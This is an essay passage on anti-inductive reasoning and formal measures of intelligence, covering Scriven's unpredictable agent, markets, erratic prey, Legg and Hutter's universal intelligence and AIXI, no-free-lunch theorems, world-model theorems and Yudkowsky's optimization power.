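The philosopher Michael Scriven criticized Simon on this point and was more interested in secret forecasts. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about escaping prediction than about which option they get. If one option is worth 20 coins and the other 1, the pleasure of surprising the predictor must be worth more than 19 coins to this person. Otherwise they would sometimes do better by taking the 20 coins and letting the predictor be right.

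Such an agent could choose by throwing dice, and with *n* equally likely options the predictor would be right once in *n* attempts on average. Scriven thought the agent could do better by working out the forecast and choosing something else. To do this, the agent has to know everything the predictor knows about them and have time to repeat the predictor's calculation. If the predictor's information implies that the agent will choose red, the agent can work this out and choose white, which makes the implication false. So if all the information is true, it can't imply any particular choice.

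Scriven concluded that some behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if an observer could explain it exactly afterwards. He didn't think this was limited to humans, since one could easily program a computer to avoid being predicted. He recognised that vague forecasts remain safe. If an agent has a hundred options, for example, one can say with some confidence that it won't pick the last one. He also recognised that an agent with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. If two people make opposite forecasts about a choice between red and green, one of them will be right.

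In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor must work out what the agent will do, the agent must work out what the predictor will conclude, and each calculation depends on the other. Scriven had assumed without saying so that both could have enough time to finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe it.

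In the simplest case, the predictor and the agent each run through the other's whole calculation and then need a moment to use the result. Each would have to take longer than the other, which is impossible, so at most one of them finishes. If the predictor finishes, the agent never discovers the forecast, and the forecast comes true. If the agent finishes, the predictor has no forecast and can only guess.

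Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there could be an agent with enough computing power to escape it. Scriven needed a single agent that could escape every predictor, which doesn't follow, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. Putnam's theorem has the same structure. For each computable predictor there is a sequence that defeats it, but some other predictor can learn that sequence.

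I think their objection succeeds against Scriven's general conclusion, but it leaves him with an interesting kind of agent.

An agent that beats a hidden forecast has to model the predictor and out-calculate it, which is an intellectual feat. The lamp is given the forecast, and dice don't need one. All three can defeat a predictor equally often, so failed predictions alone don't show which of them the predictor is facing.

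### Markets, and whether they have minds

Price patterns in financial markets tend to disappear once traders act on forecasts based on them. Liron, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, gave a more exact version of the claim that markets are anti-inductive, saying that markets lower the score of confident price forecasts.

Suppose a share has risen on 90% of Mondays, and its rises and falls are equally large. A forecaster who predicts a rise with 90% probability every Monday has an average log loss of 0.47 bits. Then traders notice the pattern and buy on Fridays, until Monday's price is as likely to fall as to rise. The same forecast now has an average loss of 1.74 bits, while a forecast of 50% would have a loss of one bit.

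Liron's version is a little too strong, because traders remove opportunities for profit, and some confident forecasts offer none. Another reader gave the example of a $100 share with a 99% chance of rising to $101 tomorrow and a 1% chance of falling to $1. Anyone can confidently forecast a rise, but can't expect to make money from it, because the share's average value tomorrow is still $100.

Events can also stay predictable when people trade on them. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row, and a contract pays $1 if the next flip is heads. By Laplace's rule, the contract should cost 10/11 of a dollar, or about 91 cents. Trading the contract doesn't change the coin's chance of landing heads, and only the change in the contract's price has an expected value of zero. Some patterns in prices also survive when everyone knows about them. One reader's example was two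 shares of the same Google stock, whose prices keep moving together however many people notice.

Another commenter thought that markets were only an extreme case of what happens whenever learners compete, with the result depending on which of them learns faster, and compared markets to bacteria. When doctors widely use a drug that kills a species of bacterium, the drug becomes less effective because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. This can happen without any bacterium learning anything. A market's tendency to defeat forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the market itself has a mind, though its traders do.

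A better argument for calling a market a mind is that its prices combine information from thousands of people and change when news arrives. The price of the coin contract even looks like a belief about the coin. A market might qualify under the broad definition, which counts any system that takes in observations and acts on the conclusions it draws as a mind. But this argument depends on how well prices follow the evidence, and it would be just as strong if prices were easy to forecast.

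It is also hard to attribute desires to a market. Dennett's intentional stance works well for traders, who want money and act accordingly. Treating the market as another agent with its own desires seems to add little to what an observer can predict from the traders and the rules of the exchange.

### Erratic prey and strategic rats

Many animals flee along erratic paths. Biologists call this protean behaviour, after Proteus, a Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. People do something similar. *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions* (2024) describes a computer game in which 277 players sometimes hunted and sometimes escaped. They changed direction by an average of 19 degrees per unit of time when escaping and 9 degrees when hunting.

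Erratic movement often helps a target evade a pursuer, but not always. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (2020) summarises three experiments in which people played the predator. In one, players caught predictable targets more often than erratic ones. In another, which used virtual reality, erratic movement made players less accurate only when it was combined with predictable movement into more complex paths. Spirals also gave players trouble, although a spiral follows an exact formula. A path can therefore defeat a pursuer without being random if it is too complicated for that pursuer to follow in time.

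Real predators can compensate for unpredictable prey. For *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (2022), researchers built robot-controlled prey that fled when a blue acara, a predatory fish, came within a set distance. Over 20 trials per fish, the prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and in a random direction each time for others. Fish facing predictable prey adjusted their approach speed to the escape angle, while those facing unpredictable prey accelerated harder during the chase. On average, both groups took about the same time to catch their prey.

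Rats can turn unpredictability on and off. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats choose repeatedly between two options while a computer program tried to predict each choice. A rat earned a reward when the program was wrong. Against weaker programs, the rats used the history of the game to outguess the program, much like Scriven's agent. Against a program they couldn't outguess, they switched to choosing at random and ignored the outcomes of earlier choices.

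Choosing at random makes sense against a program that predicts the rat's choices. Suppose a rat repeats a successful choice 70% of the time. Once the program detects this pattern, the rat wins only 30% of the trials that follow a success. By choosing at random, it wins 50% against any program, however powerful. During this random phase, the rat behaves like a non-learner, since nothing that happens affects its next choice. But it started choosing at random because its other strategies were failing, which is a clear case of adapting to new conditions, though someone who watched only the random phase would miss it.

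Choosing randomly misses chances to win when the opponent is beatable. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019) found that human players in a game between a fox and a rabbit chose more randomly after losing. Players who did this more strongly won less often, against both simulated and human opponents. The paper suggests that random choice may still be a safe default, because it stops a strong opponent from exploiting a pattern.

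### Why unreliable gadgets seem to have minds

People still tend to see minds in things they can't predict. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) gave participants descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. According to the summary in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, participants attributed human qualities to the unpredictable gadgets significantly more than to the predictable ones.

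Waytz and colleagues attribute this to a basic motive to understand and control one's surroundings. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, their co-author Nicholas Epley gives the example of drivers, who don't think about the mind of a car that starts but get angry at it when it fails to start. Treating a thing as if it had a mind also makes it seem more predictable, which may be part of why people do it.

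An unreliable gadget has no more of a mind than a reliable one, so these results are a reason to be suspicious when a market or a machine seems to have a will of its own because people keep predicting it wrongly. The car also fails Dennett's test, because an angry driver who guesses what it wants can rarely predict what it does.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A much stronger chess player is unpredictable in a different way. If a beginner could foresee all of a grandmaster's moves, she could play like a grandmaster herself. She can't foresee them all, but she can predict with great confidence that she will lose. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with the example of playing against Garry Kasparov.

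The Elo system, which most chess federations use to rate players, makes such predictions without analysing any moves. A player with a 400-point rating lead should score about 91% of the available points, and one with an 800-point lead about 99%. These forecasts work because the stronger player wants to win and knows how to, so they would fail for a grandmaster who had decided to lose.

If an opponent picks legal moves at random, nobody can foresee the moves, and studying chess doesn't help. The result is also predictable, but the random player almost always loses. A beginner who knew only that she couldn't predict her opponent's moves would therefore have to look at the results to tell which of the two she was playing. The anti-Laplacian visitor at the fairground differs from both players because, in a steady world, both her guesses and her losses are predictable.

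The lamp's success is also predictable, since it contradicts the forecast every time. But it can do this only when somebody enters the forecast in the right form, and it can do nothing else. A grandmaster can win from thousands of positions that neither player has seen before, against opponents trying to prevent it.

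## Intelligence as achieving goals across environments, 2000 to 2025

The grandmaster has a breadth that the lamp lacks, and many psychologists have had such breadth in mind when they defined intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they share. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn proposed the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and Robert Sternberg proposed the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life.

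All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with some surroundings. Success or profit implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings beforehand. Legg and Hutter combined these features in the goal-achievement definition, which emphasizes a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left any list of abilities out of their definition. A statement signed by 52 experts had mentioned reasoning, planning and abstract thought, but Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and allow that quite different ones might have the same effect. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every answer in a huge table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, whether or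 not it understood anything.

### The formula, term by term

Their formula for an agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

In the formula, π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and μ is one environment. The sum Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer program can simulate.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the rewards in one environment add up to at most 1. The agent's goal is therefore whatever the environment rewards, such as winning a game or guessing the colour of a ball.

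The remaining term, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, is the environment's weight under the standard Occam prior, where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because a fixed total cannot be divided evenly among infinitely many environments. They favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents expect simple patterns, and they point out that in ordinary intelligence tests the correct continuation of a series is the simplest one.

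Simple patterns can mislead. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "yes" earns the note and answering "no" loses it, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then, so she says "yes" and dies. A very dim player who hasn't noticed it says "no" and survives by "dumb luck". An anti-inductive player would survive too, because after twelve payments she would expect "yes" to stop paying. Her survival adds little to her score under the formula, because the exception in the thirteenth round takes extra bits to describe, which lowers the weight of the game with the gun.

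Legg and Hutter also rank some simple agents. One acts at random. Another keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This second agent scores higher than the random one because it can exploit at least some pattern in most environments. It also scores higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can do nothing outside chess. An agent that can look two rewards ahead scores higher still. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom brings a small reward. Climbing brings none, but it lets the agent slide down in the next round for sixteen times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by chance.

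The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. The name, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi. AIXI extends Solomonoff's prediction method to an agent that acts:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>.
2. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that made the observation more probable.
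3. Before each action, it calculates the expected total reward of every possible way of continuing, averaged over the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one.

No program can exactly carry out these steps or calculate Υ, because both require K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) investigates whether an approximate version could serve as a practical test.

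AIXI scores highest on average across environments, so other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* advises against riding in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with considerable knowledge of the Earth would do better here. Anyone who knew AIXI's choices in advance could also design an environment that gives them no reward, much as Putnam's diagonal argument defeats a predictor.

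### A steady world and an alternating one

Suppose there are only two environments. In each, the agent sees a bit, 0 or 1, and then guesses the next bit, a hundred times in a row. A correct guess earns 1/100, so a perfect record earns 1. In the steady environment, every bit is the same as the last, and in the alternating environment, every bit is the opposite of the last. Let the shortest programs for the steady and alternating environments be 2 and 6 bits long on the chosen reference machine. The steady environment then has a weight of 1/4 and the alternating environment a weight of 1/64.

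Four agents take the test. One always guesses "same again", one always guesses "opposite", and one tosses a coin. The fourth, the learner, starts with "same again" and switches rules whenever a guess earns nothing.

| Agent | Reward in the steady world | Reward in the alternating world | Score (steady 1/4, alternating 1/64) | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same again | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
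| Opposite | 0 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.250 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learner | 1 | 0.99 | 0.265 | 0.263 |

Swapping the weights reverses the ranking of the two fixed rules. The learner comes first either way, because it needs only one wrong guess to find out which world it is in. But if the test had only ten guesses, the learner would earn 0.9 in the alternating world, and with the weights swapped it would score 0.241, slightly less than the "opposite" rule.

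An AIXI that considered only these two worlds would behave exactly like the learner if it had the original weights. If the weights were swapped, it would start with "opposite" instead. Starting with the wrong rule leads to only one wrong guess, so AIXI's initial weights hardly matter in this test.

The anti-Laplacian visitor from the fairground isn't quite as extreme as the "opposite" rule. In the alternating world, the two colours have appeared equally often before every second guess, and if she breaks these ties by tossing a coin, she earns 0.75 on average. In the steady world she earns nothing. Her score is 0.012 with the original weights, compared with 0.254 for a visitor who uses Laplace's rule. With the weights swapped, she scores 0.188 and the Laplacian visitor scores 0.078.

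Legg and Hutter describe the random agent as the least intelligent of those that aren't actively trying to perform badly. The anti-Laplacian visitor is an exception, because she is trying to win as much as she can but, with the original weights, does much worse than the coin.

### A uniform average, where every predictor ties

It may seem fairer to give every possible sequence the same weight than to favor the steady world over the alternating one. David Wolpert and others proved the consequences of equal weighting in results that became known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

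*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates the theorems with a case that has only eight possible situations, which we can picture as the ways three balls can come out red or white. Any method of prediction gets all three balls right in one situation, two right in three situations, one right in three situations and none right in one, so its average error across the eight is one half.

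If a visitor follows a definite rule, the rule determines her first guess, so any given pattern of results, such as right, wrong, right, determines the first ball. That ball determines her second guess, and so on. Each of the eight patterns therefore comes from exactly one of the eight sequences, whichever rule she uses, so Laplace's rule, the anti-Laplacian rule and always saying "red" all do equally well on average.

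The No Free Lunch theorems measure a method's performance only on cases it hasn't seen yet. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this stops a method from getting credit for reproducing the data it learned from.

However, a uniform average assumes that past observations carry no information about the future, so it isn't a neutral starting point. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under the uniform assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The anti-inductive agent ties with the inductive one only because neither has anything to learn.

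Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss algorithms that search a finite list of options for the best one. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, these algorithms perform equally well on average only if shuffling the options in any of the problems always produces another problem in the set. A set that contains an alternating pattern, for example, must also contain every shuffled version of it. Only a negligible share of sets meet this condition, and the kinds of problem that people face in practice probably don't.

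Legg and Hutter replied to critics that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't use uniform weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, examined what happens with uniform weights. He replaced the infinite collection of environments with machines that have a limited number of states and never return to a state they have left. If all machines of the same size have the same weight, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

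Hibbard's proof pairs each machine that gives a particular reward for a particular action in a particular state with another that gives a different reward there but is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it receives the reward, and it can never return to that state afterwards. Hibbard argues that the condition that states never repeat is less artificial than it sounds, because the second law of thermodynamics probably stops the physical universe from ever repeating its exact state.

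He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past. This requirement excludes the non-learner's world but doesn't by itself favour induction. Agents can also predict the future from the past in the alternating world and with Friedman's urn, where the anti-Laplacian rule is the right way to do so.

### Choosing the reference machine

The steady world in the example gets more weight because its program is shorter, but which program is shorter depends on the reference machine. A new machine can change K only by a limited amount, but a change of four bits in each program is enough to swap the weights of the two worlds and reverse the ranking of the two fixed rules. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can affect how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people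 chose among simple machines.

Hibbard showed that, for any environment, one can build a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" simulates that environment and every other working program begins with a long string of zeros. That environment then has a weight of 1/2, and the combined weight of all the others can be made arbitrarily small.

Suppose somebody favors the alternating world and leaves a total weight of less than 0.001 for all other environments. The "opposite" rule now scores at least 0.5 and "same again" scores less than 0.001. The learner scores about 0.495, less than the "opposite" rule, which never learns anything. To prevent this, Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. He noted that the numerical operations would make the environments more like the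 physical world. Intelligence would then mean something closer to doing well in worlds like ours.

The choice of reference machine also affects how AIXI behaves. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that when the task is only to predict a computable sequence, a different machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes by at most a constant. The choice matters more for an agent that acts, because it may never take the action that would show it was wrong.

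For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very high weight. An AIXI that uses this machine will keep following the rule unless the expected reward for doing so is close to zero.

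Suppose that 90% of the balls at the fairground stall are red, and that AIXI assigns a 99% probability to the stallholder banning it for life if it ever says "red". Saying "white" wins 10% of the time, while saying "red" is worth at most 1% of the maximum, since it pays only if there is no ban. So AIXI says "white" every time. While it does, the draws fit both hypotheses equally well, so the probability it assigns to a ban never changes. AIXI therefore makes exactly the same guesses as an anti-inductive visitor, even though it forecasts the balls accurately.

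Leike and Hutter use a bad enough rule to prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a given Legg–Hutter measure. One can also keep AIXI as it is and choose a measure on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. For any rule that a program can follow, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score.

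Hutter showed earlier that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, because one can design environments that reward its behaviour and punish any other. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but the method had no stable solution. Requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one still leaves open how to choose the standard machine.

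An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior always gets the top score on the measure weighted by that prior. An anti-inductive agent that maximises expected reward under its own prior is therefore as intelligent as possible by its own standard. It scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because they use different weights. Their formula makes the case against anti-induction precise, but an anti-inductivist would not be persuaded, because they would reject its weights. The low score is still useful to anyone who expects to meet mostly steady worlds, because it indicates what such an agent would achieve in them.

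### Scores below zero

Legg and Hutter don't allow negative rewards, so their scores can't be negative. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) also allows punishments, which are negative rewards as low as −1. On its reference machine, every program begins with one of two keywords, and switching the keyword reverses the sign of every reward. Every environment therefore has a counterpart with the opposite rewards and the same weight.

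An agent also has a mirror image, which does what the agent would do if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that the mirror image's score is the agent's score with the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore 0.

This changes the results of the test with two worlds. Suppose a wrong guess now loses 1/100 and each world has a mirror image, where right guesses lose 1/100 and wrong guesses earn 1/100. The keyword adds one bit to each program, so each steady world has a weight of 1/8 and each alternating world a weight of 1/128.

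The "same again" rule earns 1 in the steady world and loses 1 in its mirror image. It does the reverse in the two alternating worlds, so it scores 0. The "opposite" rule also scores 0, as does any fairground visitor who watches the colours but not her winnings, whether she uses Laplace's rule or the anti-Laplacian one. The learner, which now changes its rule after every loss, earns at least 0.98 in each of the four worlds and scores 0.263.

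The learner's mirror image keeps its rule after a loss and changes it after a gain, and it scores −0.263. Alexander and Hutter describe a mirror image as using the original agent's ingenuity to maximise punishments. But an agent that wants rewards and is anti-inductive about them would behave the same way, because it would expect a rule that has just brought a gain to stop bringing gains. On the symmetric measure, then, an agent that is anti-inductive only about colours scores 0, while one that is anti-inductive about rewards has a negative score.

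Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign on negative scores, so that a score of −0.263 would show more intelligence than a score of 0. Getting every answer wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every answer right, and one could give the test-taker the benefit of the doubt and assume the wrong answers were deliberate. They treat the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid, with the first measuring performance and the second measuring the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

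If we ignore the sign, the agent that is anti-inductive about rewards is exactly as intelligent as the learner. But giving it the benefit of the doubt in this way would misread its goal, because it is trying to win. Unequal prizes might reveal this, as they did for the visitor who kept guessing white. Still, the agent isn't simply ignorant, because it could not lose so reliably in all four worlds without using its observations and rewards to work out which guesses win.

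### What a competent agent must contain

All these scores depend on how much weight each environment gets. Keeping to a single environment and varying the goals avoids this problem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This bears on an old dispute in artificial intelligence over whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, and that the world is its own best model.

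The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and it never changes. The agent has at least two actions available and can eventually get from any state to any other. It always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.

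A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with a δ of 0.1 is at least 90% as likely to succeed at these goals as the best possible agent.

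Let P be the true chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent different goals and watch what it does can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 90%, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 201, the error is at most about 3 percentage points. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. The bound is much less informative about rare events. With the same δ and depth, if the true chance is one in a thousand, the bound allows an error more than three times that size.

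The proof relies on either-or goals, which work much like bets. Suppose that 70% of the balls in an urn are red and the stallholder puts each ball back after drawing it. A visitor must bet either that at most *r* of the next ten balls will be red or that more than *r* will be. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of winning. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A visitor who bets well therefore changes sides at 7, and an observer can infer from that switch alone that the chance of red is about 70%.

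A visitor who has watched a thousand draws from this urn and uses the anti-Laplacian rule thinks the chance of red is about 30%, so she switches to betting on "at most" at 3. She takes the bet on "at most 3", which has a 1% chance of winning, and turns down the opposite bet, which has a 99% chance. She falls far short of the theorem's standard of competence unless δ is about 0.99, which would require almost nothing of her.

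An agent whose choices imply badly wrong probabilities can't meet a demanding standard on all such goals. In an environment that satisfies the assumptions, an agent that is highly competent at long, varied goals therefore can't act anti-inductively. It could still hold anti-inductive opinions that don't affect its actions, because the theorem is only about behaviour.

The anti-Laplacian visitor does have a model of the urn, but it is the wrong way round. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent's choices are good by the standard of its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs. It would show that this visitor puts the chance of red at roughly 30%. Anyone who knew her rule could then work out that the true figure is about 70%, so her choices, though bad, contain the information needed to make better ones.

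The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that when a goal concerns only what happens right after the next action, even a perfect agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A visitor guessing the next ball only needs to know which colour is more common, so "red" is the best guess whether its chance is 51% or 99%. This fits the lamp, which needs no model to contradict a forecast one step ahead.

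The theorem assumes that the chances never change, which is a version of Hume's principle of uniformity, so it gives a counter-inductivist no reason to accept that principle. The theorem also does not apply to Friedman's urn, where the chances change as balls are added.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not meet the theorem's standard. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error fell at about the rate expected from the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

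*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. An agent that chooses partly at random still needs a model, although observers can estimate it less precisely from the agent's choices. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required, because choices between just two sequences are enough.

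The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works internally. Even Block's gigantic table would contain a model of its environment if it did well enough at long goals, because the probabilities could be extracted from its entries. Richens and colleagues do not claim that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. Someone who thinks that a mind requires understanding or experience could accept the theorem and still deny that the table has a mind.

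## Optimization power and the space of possible minds, 2008 to 2013

Block's table is one of many strange things that might be called a mind. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software, which makes the number of possible minds infinite. He names a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman as a forerunner. Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The minds that humans might one day become surround the dot, and minds unlike either take up far more of the map. The map sits inside a larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection.

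Yudkowsky argues for caution about this space by counting the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all of them have some property has about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that one should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

A large number of candidates doesn't guarantee a counterexample, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but none is odd. Yudkowsky allows for this by speaking of "almost any kind of logically consistent property", so the number of possible minds supports his argument only once someone has shown that anti-induction is consistent and that a mind can have it. Commenters asked what he meant by a mind, since human brains counted, evolution didn't and AIXI was doubtful. He had mocked people who say that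 anything that thinks differently from them is "by definition" not a mind, but counting every program as a mind would also settle the matter by definition.

### A little grey man and a small frog

The next day, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to persuasion. Suppose a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a "little grey man" hidden under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. An argument could convince every possible mind only if something in the second machine stopped the little man, and nothing in it was built to do that. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind that processes it.

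Differing priors are a milder case. After seeing 4 red balls and 1 white one, a reasoner who uses Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another reasoner, who follows Bayes's rule just as strictly, can start from a different prior and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky writes that removing every assumption from a mind could not settle their dispute, because what remains would be a rock.

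The little man changes one output at one moment, and a machine that otherwise reasons like us is surely just as much a mind with him. Anti-inductive reasoners, by contrast, reverse a whole class of conclusions. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky describes possible minds that reason backwards in two ways. Their priors are anti-Occamian, which means that they trust a theory less the simpler it is, and anti-Laplacian, which means that they expect an event less each time it happens. If you ask them why they keep using priors that never seem to work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

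A reader asked why the space of minds should have that kind of symmetry. Another reader replied by imagining a small frog installed in any ordinary mind and trained to kick a button whenever the mind reasons inductively. The button reverses the conclusion. With balls of two colours, reversing Laplace's 5/7 gives exactly the anti-Laplacian 2/7. Adding a second frog restores the original mind, though it runs slightly slower.

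Someone suspected that anti-Laplacian minds would still be rarer, since adding a frog to reverse a mind makes it more complicated. The frog's complexity limits how much rarer they can be. If its instructions take 20 bits, a mind and its reversed version differ by at most 20 bits in Kolmogorov complexity, because adding a frog to either one produces the other. If each mind is weighted by 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, neither kind can outweigh the other by more than a factor of about a million.

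If the frog changes only what the mind announces, the mind still believes 5/7 but misreports it. For the mind to reason anti-inductively, the frog has to change the conclusion before the mind uses it, so that the mind also bets and plans on 2/7. One commenter couldn't see how a mind like that could "possibly do anything that we consider mind-like, in practice".

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

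To compare very different systems, Yudkowsky proposed a measure that looks at results and ignores how the system works. *Optimization* (2008) introduces it with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost every other way of arranging those atoms would fail to be a car at all, so whoever designed the Corolla hit a tiny target in an enormous space. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) repeats the recipe for calculating how tiny:

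1. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction.

An agent's optimization power measures, in bits, how unlikely a random choice would be to do at least as well. Twenty bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

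Suppose the fairground stallholder pays 4 coins for a correct first guess, 2 for a correct second and 1 for a correct third. A visitor can then win any total from 0 to 7, and if she tosses a coin for each guess, all eight totals are equally likely.

| Coins won | Bits if she wants to win coins | Bits if she wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
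| 3 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

Two of the eight totals, or a quarter, are at least as good as 6 coins, so winning 6 coins scores 2 bits. Every total is at least as good as 0 coins, so winning nothing scores 0 bits.

Now suppose the urn contains only red balls, and an anti-Laplacian visitor plays after watching nine draws. She guesses white three times and wins nothing. She wants coins, so she scores 0 bits, but an observer who thought she was trying to lose would give her 3 bits, the highest score possible. The measure takes her preferences as an input, so the observer has to determine them some other way.

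Her zero is also below the 1.09 bits that a visitor averages by tossing a coin for every guess. Luck often produces a good outcome, so a few bits are weak evidence that anybody was optimizing. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a low score can even be evidence against optimization. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that there was none, even though chance produces such an outcome only once in 1,024 tries.

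### Repairs, and the problem of the baseline

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that optimization power measures how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. A machine's plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan and only slightly better. The reply in the comments was that some problems are like that. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, one bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

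The score also depends on how many outcomes are on the list. A machine whose goal is to print the smallest number it can will print 0. This easy choice scores 33 bits if the machine can print numbers of up to ten digits, and 66 bits if it can print up to twenty. Another commenter compared a subtraction problem with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, but any calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a fast method that works for all such formulas.

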